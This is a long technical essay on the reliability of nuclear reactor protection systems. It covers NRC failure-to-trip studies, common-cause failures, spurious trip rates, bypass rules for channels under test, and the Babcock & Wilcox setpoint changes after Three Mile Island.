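The NRC commissioned a series of studies, NUREG/CR-5500, to estimate how often protection systems would fail to trip a reactor on demand. Engineers reviewed about 25,000 records from plants built by the four American reactor suppliers.

Failures of a whole protection system are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. Combustion Engineering reactors, for example, had 612 unplanned trips between 1984 and 1998 without one such failure. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the chance of failure was below about 1 in 200. Showing this way that the chance was below 7.5 in a million would take about 400,000 trips without a failure, or nearly 10,000 years at those reactors' average of about 41 trips a year.

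Earlier estimates had varied widely for this reason. In 1976 the Electric Power Research Institute calculated a failure probability of 0.7 in a million from 110,000 trips without a failure, most of them in naval reactors. In 1978 the NRC obtained 110 in a million from one failure, at the Kahl reactor in Germany, in about 700 reactor-years. The NRC recommended using 30 in a million to allow for expected improvements.

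The later studies used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of component failures that could stop the rods from dropping. Analysts estimated the probability of each component failure from plant records and tests, then calculated the probability that the whole system would fail. The table gives their mean estimates.

| Reactor design | Failures to trip per million demands, automatic system only | With a manual trip as backup | Share from common causes |
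|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, analogue channels | 22 | 5.5 | About 95% |
| General Electric, relay logic | 5.8 | 2.6 | Nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering, four versions | 6.5–7.5 | 1.6–5.7 | About 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee type | 0.78 | 0.0087 | Over 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1.6 | 0.84 | Over 99% |

The first column covers the whole path from sensor to rod, and the suppliers do not all use the same voting logic. The estimates are also uncertain, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 5.8 to 57 in a million for the Westinghouse design and 0.13 to 2.4 in a million for the Oconee type. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two designs is probably real. The manual-trip column assumes that operators fail to act once in 100 demands.

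Common-cause failures dominate every estimate. In the General Electric system, combinations of independent failures contribute less than 0.1% of the total. A 1984 event, in which an unsuitable seat material affected all of the valves that start a scram, had the most influence on that system's common-cause estimate. Similar problems affected fewer valves in 1994. The analysts said that requiring plants to test 10% of the rods every four months helped catch such gradual faults before they became catastrophic.

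Much of the remaining risk comes from equipment that acts after the vote. In Combustion Engineering plants with eight breakers, the trip relays and breakers account for 78% of the calculated failure probability, and the channels account for 10%.

Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, found a similar weakness in the Westinghouse design. Each of its two logic trains has one driver card that controls the undervoltage coil of a trip breaker. A common-cause failure of both cards accounts for 46% of the automatic system's failure probability, compared with 11.5% for the bistables. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989 while the reactor was shut down, and staff discovered the failures before restarting it. The manufacturer later changed the card, and plants improved their procedures.

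According to Eide, no one had updated the Westinghouse study by 2016. In records from 1998 to 2015 for plants with the same solid-state logic, he found one failure in about 6,500 driver-card tests and no case in which both cards failed. The estimated failure probability of another type of logic card had fallen from 380 to 48 in a million, but the estimate for a processor in Westinghouse's digital channels had risen from 97 to about 610 in a million. Eide warned that this increase might be misleading because the earlier study had treated failures found during tests differently.

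Researchers have continued to revise the common-cause failure estimates that plants use in their risk models. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) provides one set, issued for the NRC. Ma's more recent work adds separate estimates for different causes of failure and different types of component.

### What diversity adds

The simplest form of diversity is to measure more than one quantity. If a reactor loses its feedwater, for instance, the coolant heats up and its pressure rises. A system that also calculates how close the fuel is to overheating can still trip the reactor even if every pressure channel has failed.

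The main calculation in the Combustion Engineering study assumed two trip signals for each emergency, and the channels contributed 10.4% to 12.0% of the total failure probability. With a third signal, their contribution fell to 4.3% to 5.0%. The analysts considered the lower figures more realistic because they expected at least three signals in almost every emergency that required a trip.

Using different sensors does not protect against the failure of a relay or breaker that they share. For that reason, an American rule issued in the mid-1980s also requires equipment that can respond if the normal trip fails. In Combustion Engineering plants, this equipment uses separate trip signals and cuts power to the rod drives farther upstream, at the motor-generator sets that supply them. New designs continue this approach. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter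 7* (2025) describes a small reactor with a primary protection system and a separate diverse one.

The protection system in Babcock & Wilcox reactors can release the control rods by opening the trip breakers or by turning off the electronic switches that feed the rod drive motors, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, either method drops all the rods. At the other plants, which follow the design of Oconee in South Carolina, the breakers drop the safety rods and the electronic switches drop the regulating rods.

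The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* gives the Davis-Besse arrangement about twice the failure probability of the Oconee type, even though either release method at Davis-Besse can drop every rod. Oconee has both a different release method and a different group of rods to drop, so the calculation found no significant contribution from stuck rods. That advantage holds only if the same fault doesn't jam both groups.

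An operator who trips the reactor by hand can also provide diversity if the manual signal avoids the failed equipment. At Palo Verde, the manual signal bypasses the trip relays and acts directly on the breakers, which reduces the calculated failure probability by 78%. At Palisades in Michigan and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the manual signal acted through the same final relays as the automatic one, so the reduction was only 13%.

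If all four channels ran identical software, they would all contain the same programming errors. The prototype that Shin and colleagues tested therefore uses two processors in each channel, from different manufacturers and with different operating systems. Either processor can start the channel's trip output. This protects against a fault that disables one type, but a false output from either type can also produce a false vote, and the reactor would trip if the same type did this in two or more channels.

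The team tested one channel with 7,000 sets of simulated readings for low water level in a steam generator, and every output was correct. The test is too small to support their conclusion that this strongly indicated error-free software. By their own formula, about 6,900 successful trials give only 50% confidence that the software works at least 9,999 times in 10,000, and 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials. Using different processors also cannot correct a mistake in the specification that both follow.

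Adding a second, different system to the four-channel one in the beta-factor example shows the value of diversity. Either system can trip the reactor, and each misses 503 trips per million demands. If they fail independently, both miss only about 0.25 per million. If 1% of one system's failures also disable the other, both miss about 5 per million, still a hundredth of the rate for one system alone. False trips roughly double, from 1,034 to about 2,070 per million periods, because either system can cause one.

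### Calculating the spurious trip rate

A designer who calculates only missed trips may overlook spurious ones. Ye points out that the two main international standards for automatic safety systems in industry, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, give no formula for the spurious trip rate. Yet IEC 61511, which covers process plants such as refineries, requires designers to specify the maximum acceptable rate for each safety function.

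The rate of false trips from independent faults depends on how quickly technicians repair a channel that votes falsely. Suppose each channel votes falsely at a rate λ and takes time T to repair. In a four-channel system, the first false vote occurs at a rate of 4λ, and the chance that one of the other three channels also votes falsely before the repair is finished is about 3λT. Two-out-of-four logic therefore trips falsely at a rate of about 12λ²T. The same reasoning gives 3λ × 2λT, or 6λ²T, for two-out-of-three logic, so the fourth channel again doubles the rate.

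Common causes add a further βλ. For two-out-of-four logic, Ye's full formula is

spurious trip rate = 12[(1 − β)λ]²T + βλ.

Suppose each channel votes falsely once in ten years, a repair takes one day, and β is 0.05. Independent faults would then cause a false trip about once in 3,400 years, and common-cause faults would cause one about every 200 years. Going from three channels to four would raise the total rate by only about 3%, because both arrangements have the same common-cause term. One-out-of-two logic would produce a false trip about every five years.

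In these conditions, an owner who wants fewer false trips would do better to look for shared causes than to remove a channel. One possible shared cause in Eide's records is electrical noise that affected two logic cards and caused both a reactor trip and a signal to start emergency cooling. The β for false votes may differ from the β for missed trips, so designers need separate evidence for each.

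The standards give no formula, so designers have to find one elsewhere, and some published formulas are wrong. Ye identifies an error in the formula for two-out-of-four logic given in a 2002 technical report from ISA, an American instrumentation society. The formula does not account for the fact that three of the four channels must avoid false votes to prevent a spurious trip. The oil company Saudi Aramco took its formulas from that report.

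An incorrect spurious trip rate can eventually weaken protection as well as interrupt production. Ye notes that operators who see too many false trips may lose trust in a safety system and bypass it, sometimes permanently. The calculated chance of a missed trip then no longer applies, because a bypassed system cannot respond.

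## Whether to bypass or trip a channel under test

Technicians have to test each channel while the reactor is running, and sometimes they cannot repair a broken channel immediately. In either case, the channel's vote is unreliable, so operators must choose how the voting logic treats it.

When operators test one channel of a two-out-of-four system, they can either bypass it or put it in the tripped state. Bypassing the channel removes its vote and leaves the other three working as two-out-of-three logic. If the channel is tripped instead, it votes for a shutdown throughout the test. The other three then work as one-out-of-three logic, so a single false vote among them shuts the reactor down.

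The voting formulas from the previous section give the following results when each channel has a 1% chance of either error. The last two columns assume that 5% of errors affect every channel at once.

| State of the four channels | Missed trips per million demands | False trips per million periods | Missed, with common causes | False, with common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 4 | 592 | 503 | 1,034 |
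| One bypassed | 298 | 298 | 769 | 769 |
| One tripped | 1 | 29,701 | 501 | 28,700 |

If channels fail independently, bypassing one raises missed trips from 4 per million, the rate with all four working, to about 300 per million, but halves false trips. Tripping the channel instead cuts missed trips to 1 per million but causes a false trip in about 3 of every 100 periods. Common-cause failures remove most of this reduction in missed trips, and false trips are still 37 times as common as with a bypass.

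Tripping the channel instead of bypassing it prevents 297 missed trips per million demands but adds 29,403 false trips per million periods. If there is one real demand per period, tripping is better when a missed trip is more than 99 times as bad as a false one. If there is one demand every 100 periods, a missed trip must be more than 9,900 times as bad. With the earlier ratio of 1,000, tripping would be right in the first case and bypassing in the second.

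### The owners' case for bypass

In 1988 the NRC agreed to let owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors test their channels every six months instead of every month, on the condition that a failed channel could stay in bypass for only 48 hours before operators had to trip it. Several plants already had permission to leave one channel in bypass indefinitely. The owners appealed, and told the NRC in a November 1989 letter that no plant was adopting the longer test interval until the agency had reviewed their case.

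Staff could complete most repairs within 48 hours. The owners were concerned about the exceptions, such as a sensor attached to a pressurised pipe. At Oconee, several temperature detectors had failed in places where staff could not repair them until the next refuelling.

*Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989) sets out the owners' argument that bypass is the safer state for a channel that stays broken. It estimates 0.29 spurious trips per reactor-year with the channel bypassed, the same as with four working channels. Errors during testing caused all of the estimated trips with the channel bypassed.

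Tripping the broken channel would raise the rate. Technicians test the trip breakers every week, and each test puts one vote for a trip into the logic. A second vote from the broken channel would trip the reactor, so they would have to bypass that channel before each test and trip it again afterwards. The analysts assumed that errors rise in proportion to this extra handling, which brought the rate to 0.50.

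Random false votes would add another 0.23 spurious trips per reactor-year, bringing the total to 0.73. Four plants had recorded five such votes in about 22 reactor-years, and each would have tripped the reactor if another channel had already been in the tripped state.

Whether the channel was bypassed or tripped made less difference to missed trips. At Davis-Besse, the estimated chance of a missed trip was 30 in a billion demands with the channel bypassed and 9 in a billion with it tripped. At Oconee, it was about 1 in a million either way, because most of the risk came from breaker failures.

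To compare the two errors, the analysts estimated how often each would lead to a core melt. They gave each spurious trip a 3.7 in 10 million chance of melting the core. They multiplied the chance of a missed trip by 0.2 per year, which combines how often a trip is needed with how likely the core is to melt without one.

| Design and state of the broken channel | Core melts per billion reactor-years from missed trips | From spurious trips | Total |
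|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, bypassed | 6 | 107 | 113 |
| Davis-Besse, tripped | 1.8 | 270 | 272 |
| Oconee, bypassed | 200 | 107 | 307 |
| Oconee, tripped | 200 | 270 | 470 |

Bypass has the lower total for both designs only because the analysts counted spurious trips as a safety risk. Without that column, tripping the channel would be safer at Davis-Besse, and the two options would be equally safe at Oconee.

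The case for bypass needs only a rough estimate of the harm from a spurious trip. At Davis-Besse, bypass is safer as long as a spurious trip has more than about a 1 in 100 million chance of melting the core. The NRC's estimate for the complicated 2024 trip at Waterford was about 600 times that, so bypass would stop being safer only if an ordinary trip were about 600 times less likely to melt the core than the Waterford trip.

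The estimate for missed trips is less certain. The NRC's later reliability study estimated the failure probability of the automatic system at Davis-Besse at 1.6 in a million, about 180 times the owners' figure, though the two studies may not have counted the same failures. Tripping the channel would be safer if a bypass raised the chance of a missed trip by more than about 0.8 in a million. By the owners' estimates, a bypass adds only a fortieth of that, but 0.8 in a million is half the later study's failure probability for the whole system. Bypassing is probably still safer, since it weakens only the channels and not the equipment after the vote, but the margin is much narrower than the owners calculated.

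In both designs the choice changes the calculated risk by only about one core melt in 6 million reactor-years spent with a broken channel. But at $1.3 million per trip, the extra 0.44 trips a year would cost an owner about $570,000 annually, so the owners also had a commercial reason to prefer bypass.

### What the NRC decided

The NRC had objected that it had never reviewed the Babcock and Wilcox system as a three-channel one. It had also based the 48 hours on repair information from Combustion Engineering, a different supplier. The owners replied that theirs was a four-channel system with a bypass, and that the regulator had accepted this arrangement at Arkansas Nuclear One in 1973.

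The NRC issued its evaluation of the owners' new analysis on 8 July 1992, and its model operating rules for these reactors cite that evaluation to justify dropping the time limit. Under the NRC's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2004), operators have one hour to put a failed channel in bypass or in trip. They may then run the reactor indefinitely with the channel in either state.

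The owners got what they had asked for, but the rules do not rank bypass as the safer choice. Their stated justification is that the system can still trip the reactor after one more random failure, which is true whether the channel is bypassed or tripped. This criterion covers only missed trips and leaves out the difference in spurious trips, which was the basis of the owners' case.

Westinghouse plants have had stricter limits. For some trip signals, NRC's *RTS Instrumentation* (2001) requires operators to trip a failed channel within six hours or shut the reactor down. They may bypass the failed channel for up to four hours while they test another. Without that allowance, a test signal in the second channel could complete the vote and trip the reactor.

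### Containing the risk of a bypass

Time limits exist because operating rules normally require every redundant component to work. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that when one does not, operators must act within a specified time to put the plant in a safe condition.

A time limit on bypass helps more the longer a channel would otherwise stay bypassed. In the example with independent channels, a 48-hour bypass in a year raises the average chance of a missed trip from 4 to 5.6 per million demands, and a six-month bypass raises it to 151. With common causes included, the average rises from 503 to about 505 for the short bypass and to 636 for the long one. A limit therefore achieves less in a system whose failures mostly have shared causes. When the limit expires, operators must either trip the channel or shut down the reactor.

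A second bypass would be much more dangerous than the first. If the logic still required two votes, both remaining channels would have to work, and missed trips would rise from 298 to 19,900 per million demands. The Babcock and Wilcox design prevents a second bypass with an interlock. The relay that bypasses a channel gets its current through contacts in the other three channels, and a bypass in any of them breaks that circuit, so turning the key on a second channel has no effect.

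If two channels fail, the model rules require operators to bypass one and trip the other. Tripping both would shut down the reactor, and bypassing both would allow one further failure to prevent a trip. With one in each state, either of the two working channels can trip the reactor. In the example, this gives 100 missed trips per million demands and 19,900 false trips per million periods. The arrangement therefore protects the core but makes a false trip likely if it lasts. If more than two channels fail, operators generally have six hours to shut down. For the trips that respond to a loss of the turbine or feedwater pumps, they only need to reduce power to a level where the plant does not rely on those signals.

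Some designs change the voting rule automatically. A patent titled *Power supply with nuclear reactor* describes logic that needs two votes out of four in normal operation, two out of three after one bypass, and one out of two after a second. A third bypass trips the reactor. The logic does this separately for each measured quantity, so bypassing one pressure sensor leaves all four votes on coolant flow in place. Operators do not have to remember to put the second failed channel in trip, but once they bypass a second sensor of the same kind, a single false vote can trip the reactor.

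### How often to test, and generic issue 120

A channel is out of normal service during each test, but without tests a failed channel could go unnoticed until the reactor needed it. Suppose a channel develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With monthly tests, each fault lasts half a month on average before it is found, so the channel is failed about 0.4% of the time. With tests every six months, this rises to 2.5%.

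More frequent testing also gives technicians more chances to trip the reactor by mistake. Enzinna and colleagues put the rate at 0.50 spurious trips per reactor-year when channels are tested monthly and 0.29 when they are tested every six months.

The owners later asked to extend the interval between tests of the trip breakers and related equipment from one month to six as well. In its January 1998 evaluation, the NRC accepted that breaker failures had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level after improvements made in response to the Salem failures. But it considered five years of data too little to justify six months, partly because there was too little operating history with intervals longer than one month. The owners reduced their request to three months, and the NRC approved it. The NRC had already allowed that interval at Combustion Engineering plants with the same model of breaker,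 although their owners' group had no verifiable record of breaker failures at that interval.

Some older plants had the opposite problem: they could not test enough of the protection system while running. NRC staff raised this in 1985 as a generic issue, the agency's term for a safety question that affects many plants. According to NRC's *Issue 120*, it concerned 42 reactors. Some of these plants could test part of the system only during shutdowns, typically every 18 months, although the NRC's standard rules favoured testing every six months.

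The two possible solutions were to excuse plants that had no practical way to change their design, or to install key-operated bypass switches so that the system could run on two-out-of-three logic during a test. The analysts assumed that a fifth of the relays in each system were affected. In data from another plant, relays tested every 18 months were about three times as likely to fail on demand as those tested every six months, as the calculation for hidden faults predicts.

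The NRC estimated that more frequent tests would reduce the frequency of core melting by about one in a million per reactor-year, at an average cost of $300,000 per plant. Over a plant's remaining life, this would avoid an average of 162 person-rem, a measure of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, at a cost of about $1,900 per person-rem. The 162 figure may be too high, because the analysts derived an annual benefit of 4.8 person-rem for each boiling-water reactor but used 7.1 in the total. With 4.8 throughout, the average would be about 115 person-rem and the cost about $2,600 per person-rem.

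The NRC gave the issue medium priority and closed it in March 1993 without new requirements. It noted that tests at power can disturb other safety systems, and that human error and reduced redundancy during tests could offset some of the benefit. The risk estimate included neither effect.

### Testing without a bypass

Automatic testing could avoid much of this conflict, but existing systems still generally need an operator to start the test and a bypass while it runs. *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic* (Jhee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built into the chip that compares each reading with its setpoint.

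At set intervals, the test logic reads the current value and setpoint and generates an artificial reading beyond the setpoint. For a high-power trip, the test reading is

test reading = current reading + margin to the setpoint × K,

where K is greater than 1. If power is 90%, the setpoint is 100% and K is 1.2, the test reading is 102%, so a working channel should call for a trip. The chip attaches an identifying tag to the test signal and to the result. Tagged results go only to the test logic, which checks them and reports a pass or failure to a maintenance panel. They never reach the vote, so the test should not count towards a trip.

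If this works in a real plant, all four channels could keep voting during routine tests. Operators could also test more often without extra handling by technicians, which would reveal hidden faults sooner and remove a source of spurious trips. A broken channel would still have to go into bypass or trip. The artificial reading enters after the sensor, so the test would not detect sensor drift.

The tags that mark test signals could fail. If a fault let test results reach the vote, two channels testing at the same time could trip the reactor. Identical chips could all share such a fault. Staggering the tests would reduce the risk of a false trip. A fault that tagged real signals as tests would be worse, because it would block genuine votes.

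So far the team has only simulated the sequence of steps and has not built the design in hardware. The simulation went through every step, but it used a simple substitute for the protection logic. The team still has to show that the test stays isolated from the trip function, and to determine how many faults it detects and whether it slows the channel's response.

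## The Babcock and Wilcox trip setpoint, lowered in 1979 and cleared to rise again in 1986

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had the owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors make them trip sooner. The changes kept a troublesome valve shut but also caused extra trips. In 1985 the owners asked to reverse some of the changes, and in April 1986 the NRC agreed that the high-pressure setpoint could return to its original value.

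### Three changes after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island 2 lost its feedwater. A relief valve on the pressuriser opened during the first surge in pressure, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). The valve then stuck open, and the loss of coolant led to severe core damage. Operators could have stopped the leak by closing a block valve in the same line, but they did not do so for more than two hours.

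In Babcock and Wilcox plants at that time, the relief valve opened at 2,255 psig and the reactor tripped at 2,355. The Westinghouse sequence described earlier also opens relief valves before the trip. This order prevents some trips, because venting steam may stop the pressure rising, but it opens the valve often. *Report on Power-Operated Relief Valve Opening Probability* (Trimble, 1981) listed 148 trips before the accident in which the valve had opened. It had stuck open ten times, five of them through mechanical failure. The owners assumed 250 openings in all and estimated a 2% chance of mechanical sticking each time.

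The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) told owners to use the relief valve less and to trip the reactor promptly when pressure rose, so that the core would add less heat. It asked them to consider setpoints that would trip the reactor early enough to keep the relief valve shut in any expected disturbance, without causing the safety valves to open more often. Plants made three main changes in response.

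| Equipment | Before | After | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure trip | 2,355 psig | 2,300 psig | Cut the reactor's heat earlier in a pressure surge |
| Relief valve | Opens at 2,255 psig | Opens at 2,450 psig | Keep the valve shut until well after the trip |
| Response to a turbine trip | Reduce reactor power | Trip the reactor if power is above 20% | Stop the reactor before the pressure rises |

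A Florida plant's June 1979 filing, *Revisions to Technical Specification Change Request No. 39*, shows the lowered high-pressure limit.

The valve opened far less often under the new settings. By January 1981 the owners had identified 190 trips that had opened it or would have opened it under the old settings. Only three would have opened it under the new ones.

However, the old settings had also allowed the plants to get through many disturbances without a trip. When the turbine stopped or a feedwater pump failed, the control system inserted control rods to reduce power to a level the remaining equipment could handle, a response called a runback. Until power came down, the reactor produced more heat than the steam generators could remove, and pressure rose. The relief valve vented steam, which helped keep the pressure below the trip setpoint.

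The B&W Owners Group (1985, BAW-1890) listed successful runbacks at one station over five and a half years before 1979. Fourteen followed a turbine trip or a sudden loss of electrical load, some of them from full power. Another fourteen followed the loss of one of the two main feedwater pumps.

After 1979 the relief valve stayed shut during these surges, and the pressure could rise 55 psi less before the reactor tripped. Losing one feedwater pump nearly always tripped the reactor. A turbine trip above 20% power tripped it automatically, before a runback could begin. *Basis for Raising Arming Threshold for Anticipatory Reactor Trip on Turbine Trip* (Tally and Weimer, 1986) explains that the threshold was 20% because engineers expected runbacks from higher power to end in a high-pressure trip anyway with the new pressure settings.

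The owners first tried to restore all the original settings. Babcock & Wilcox's *PORV Reliability Study and Set Point Analysis* (1984) describes a design from May 1980 that would have closed the block valve automatically if the relief valve stuck. It would have made isolating a stuck valve 25 times more reliable, but the calculated failure rate was still too high.

The 1985 proposal was more modest. It would leave the relief valve setpoint at 2,450 psig and only return the high-pressure trip to 2,355 psig and raise the power threshold for the turbine signal to 45%.

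### The evidence of extra trips

The owners collected records of 186 trips at seven reactors from 1980 to 1984, or 5.3 per reactor per year. High-pressure trips were no more common than before 1979. But the new signals tripped the reactor as soon as it lost its turbine or both main feedwater pumps, before the pressure could reach the trip setpoint. When the owners counted these trips with the high-pressure ones, the rate had doubled.

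The comparison may understate the effect of the changes, because the earlier period includes the plants' first years of commercial operation, when reactors tend to trip most often.

Analysts estimated how many trips a higher setpoint would have avoided by examining the 47 high-pressure trips, out of about 65, that had good enough records. They judged that twelve had a good chance of being avoided, mostly because the pressure had risen slowly. If pressure rises by 1 or 2 psi per second, an extra 55 psi gives an operator roughly 30 seconds to a minute. That may be long enough to notice a failed instrument and switch to another. The analysts did not expect operators to prevent a trip after a sudden loss of electrical load, which raises the pressure much faster.

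Some of these judgements look generous. The owners' data include the rate of pressure rise for nine of the twelve trips, and in five of those nine it was between 4 and 5 psi per second. At that rate, the pressure would have risen through the extra 55 psi in only 11 to 14 seconds, so avoiding those trips would have depended largely on the automatic controls.

The analysts also counted twelve turbine trips that began at 40% power or less. Without all 24 trips, the average would have fallen from 5.3 to 4.6 trips per reactor per year, or 13%. The owners forecast a reduction of about 10%.

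Six of the twelve turbine trips are listed as starting below 20% power, one of them at 4%. The automatic trip should not have been active at those levels, so raising its threshold might not have prevented them. The NRC staff evaluations that Pastis (1986) forwarded to the owner of Oconee in *Acceptance of Babcock & Wilcox Topical Reports BAW-1890 and BAW-1893 for Reference* nevertheless place all twelve between 20% and 40%. If those six are not counted as preventable, the average would have fallen only to 4.8. That is still a reduction of nearly 10%, so the discrepancy does not undermine the forecast.

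### Estimating how often the relief valve would open

In 1980 the NRC required that the relief valve open in fewer than 5% of the pressure surges that tripped the reactor, and that leaks caused by the valve sticking open be rare.

Raising the trip setpoint to 2,355 psig would narrow the gap between the trip and the opening of the relief valve from 150 psi to 95 psi. Pressure keeps rising for a few seconds after a trip, until the core's heat output has fallen far enough. The owners had to show that this overshoot would seldom open the valve.

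Pressure overshot the setpoint by 10 psi or less in 33 of the same 47 high-pressure trips. The overshoot exceeded 40 psi in only three, and the largest was 51 psi, at Davis-Besse in February 1980.

All of those trips had occurred near 2,300 psig, so the analysts used a computer model of the plant to check whether the overshoot would grow at the higher setpoint. They modelled a turbine trip from full power without the automatic turbine signal. The overshoot was 50 psi with the trip at 2,300 psig and 30 psi with the trip at 2,355 psig. By the time the coolant reaches the higher pressure, safety valves on the steam lines have opened or are about to open, and the escaping steam helps remove heat. The analysts did not rely on this reduction and used the overshoots recorded at 2,300 psig.

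They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen errors. Each trial raised the true pressure in steps of 2 psi. Four channels read that pressure, each with its own error, and the reactor tripped when two of them reached the setpoint. The program then added an overshoot of 10 to 60 psi, drawn from a curve based on the plant records. It sent the higher of two channel readings to the relief valve's controls, added the errors in those controls and checked whether the valve would open.

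The analysts allowed for further errors of up to 5 psi in each setpoint, always in the direction that narrowed the gap. The NRC noted that this counted some instrument error twice, because the plant records already included it.

The valve opened once in 100,000 trials with the trip at 2,355 psig. The owners also tried two higher setpoints.

| Trip setpoint (psig) | Gap below the relief valve (psi) | Simulated valve openings |
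|---|---|---|
| 2,355 | 95 | 1 |
| 2,365 | 85 | 55 |
| 2,375 | 75 | 1,485 |

If all three runs had 100,000 trials, the relief valve would open in about 1.5% of trips at the highest setpoint, which still meets the 5% requirement. Openings rise steeply with the setpoint, and an increase of only 20 psi would have made the valve open more than a thousand times as often.

The result of 1 in 100,000 is less secure than it looks, because it depends on the 60 psi cap. With a gap of 95 psi, an overshoot of 60 opens the valve only if instrument errors make up the other 35. Without the cap, the analysts' curve, an exponential that starts at 10 psi and has a scale of 16.4 psi, gives the chance of an overshoot above 95 psi as

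exp[−(95 − 10) / 16.4] = 0.0056,

or about 1 in 180 trips, before any instrument error.

The owners' 1981 analysis leads to a similar figure. It described the overshoot by a bell curve with a mean of 26.6 psi and a standard deviation of 27.5 psi. That curve gives about a 1 in 150 chance that the overshoot exceeds the new 95 psi gap.

Both figures are probably too high. The exponential curve predicts an overshoot above 50 psi in about 9% of trips, but the records show one in 47, or 2%. The bell curve came from trips in which the relief valve had opened, so the analysts had to estimate how far the pressure would have risen with the valve shut. The NRC staff agreed that the newer data were more realistic.

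This part of the owners' case does not depend on the exact result, because the valve would open in well under 5% of trips either way. The plant records support it more directly. The highest peak in the 47 trips was 2,336 psig, and adding 55 psi gives 2,391 psig, still 59 psi below the relief valve's setpoint.

The 5% requirement had a weaker basis. In *Multi Plant Action Item II.K.3.7*, written in early 1982, NRC project manager DiIanni reported knowing of no technical reason for choosing that figure and warned that meeting it could create a "false sense of security", because it did not cover occasions when operators opened the valve themselves.

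### Raising the power threshold for turbine trips

When a turbine trips, steam can still flow directly to the condenser or out to the atmosphere. A runback succeeds if the reactor's power falls to the level these routes can handle before the pressure reaches the trip setpoint.

Tally and Weimer modelled a plant similar to Rancho Seco in California. In most of their cases, these routes could carry 15% of full steam flow. As coolant pressure approached 2,355 psig, the first group of safety valves on the steam lines also opened, adding 28% for a total of 43%.

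In a simulated turbine trip from 30% power, coolant pressure peaked at 2,256 psig. From 40% power it peaked at 2,335 psig, which would trip a reactor set at 2,300 psig but not one set at 2,355 psig. The higher power threshold therefore depended on the higher pressure setpoint.

The results also suggest that the 20% threshold was too strict from the start. Tally and Weimer concluded that all the plants should be able to survive a turbine trip from 30% power even with the high-pressure trip at 2,300 psig. Any automatic trips between 20% and 30% power were probably unnecessary.

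The amount of steam a plant can release without its turbine depends on its valves. Tally and Weimer estimated that runbacks could succeed from 45% power at Oconee and Rancho Seco, 55% at Davis-Besse and 75% at Three Mile Island 1. A threshold of 45% suited Oconee and Rancho Seco, the least capable of these plants.

The estimate allowed for some runbacks to fail. Twelve turbine trips in 35 reactor-years is a rate of 0.34 per reactor-year. If 30% of the runbacks failed, about 0.10 turbine trips per reactor-year would become high-pressure trips, and the other 0.24 would not trip the reactor. With so few added high-pressure trips, the estimated number of relief valve openings barely changed.

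The owners argued that the valve would rarely open after a turbine trip, even without an automatic turbine signal. They still kept the signal for higher power levels, where a runback was more likely to fail.

### A calculated leak rate above the stated limit

The NRC's other requirement concerned leaks through a relief valve that stuck open. The staff started with the 65 high-pressure trips in 35 reactor-years, or 1.86 per reactor-year. At one opening per 100,000 trips, these would open the valve 0.0000186 times per reactor-year, compared with about 0.08 times from other causes.

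| Cause of the relief valve opening | Openings per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Operators opening it under emergency guidelines | 0.077 |
| Faults in instruments and controls | 0.0017 |
| Overcooling that starts emergency injection | 0.00084 |
| Delayed backup feedwater | 0.00076 |
| High-pressure trips, with the setpoint at 2,355 psig | 0.00002 |

The staff used a total of 0.0806 openings per reactor-year. Multiplying this by the 2% chance of sticking gives 0.0016 leaks per reactor-year, or about one every 620 reactor-years.

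The staff's 25 April 1986 evaluation of the turbine signal gives the limit as 0.001 leaks per reactor-year. The staff concluded that the plants met the requirement, although the calculated rate is 60% above that limit.

The staff's explanation is in the evaluation of the pressure setpoint, dated three days earlier, which states the requirement differently. It says the valve must not contribute significantly to the probability of a small leak, judged against WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accident risks. The staff accepted 0.0016 because it fell within the range in that study. The later evaluation relied on this conclusion without comparing 0.0016 with 0.001.

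The NRC staff had already used the same test in *NUREG-0737 Items II.K.3.1* (1983), where they accepted an estimate of 0.0031 for Combustion Engineering plants because it fell within WASH-1400's range of 0.0001 to 0.01. The limit of 0.001 was WASH-1400's median estimate.

This makes the test much looser. The range of estimates reflects analysts' uncertainty about how often small leaks occur, and a rate within it may still be unacceptable. At 0.0016 per reactor-year, leaks through this one valve would be more frequent than the study's median estimate for small leaks of this kind from any source, which is hard to call an insignificant contribution.

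There were better reasons to approve the change. High-pressure trips account for only about one in 4,300 of the calculated valve openings, so the leak rate would still have been 0.0016 if the setpoint had stayed at 2,300 psig. Even if the valve opened in 1 of every 180 high-pressure trips, as the uncapped curve suggests, the rate would rise only to about 0.0018.

The estimate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody closes the block valve. For the Combustion Engineering plants, the staff had assumed that operators would fail to close it 5% of the time. The same assumption would reduce the Babcock and Wilcox figure from 0.0016 to 0.00008, far below the limit. A cautious analyst might give operators less credit because of the long delay at Three Mile Island, but they would need to close the valve in only about 40% of cases to bring the rate below 0.001.

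Most of the 0.0016 comes from the estimate of how often operators open the relief valve, which is uncertain. They might open it after a tube bursts in a steam generator, to lower the coolant pressure and slow the leak. By 1981, no tube had ruptured in about 45 reactor-years at these plants. The owners assumed a rate of ln 2 / 45, or 0.0154 ruptures per reactor-year, which would give an even chance of seeing none in that time. A rupture combined with a power failure could require up to 23 openings, and a small allowance for such events brought the estimate to 0.0158 openings per reactor-year.

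The Franklin Research Center, a contractor that reviewed the owners' work for the NRC, raised this to 0.077. With the owners' figure, the total leak rate would have been about 0.0004, within the limit.

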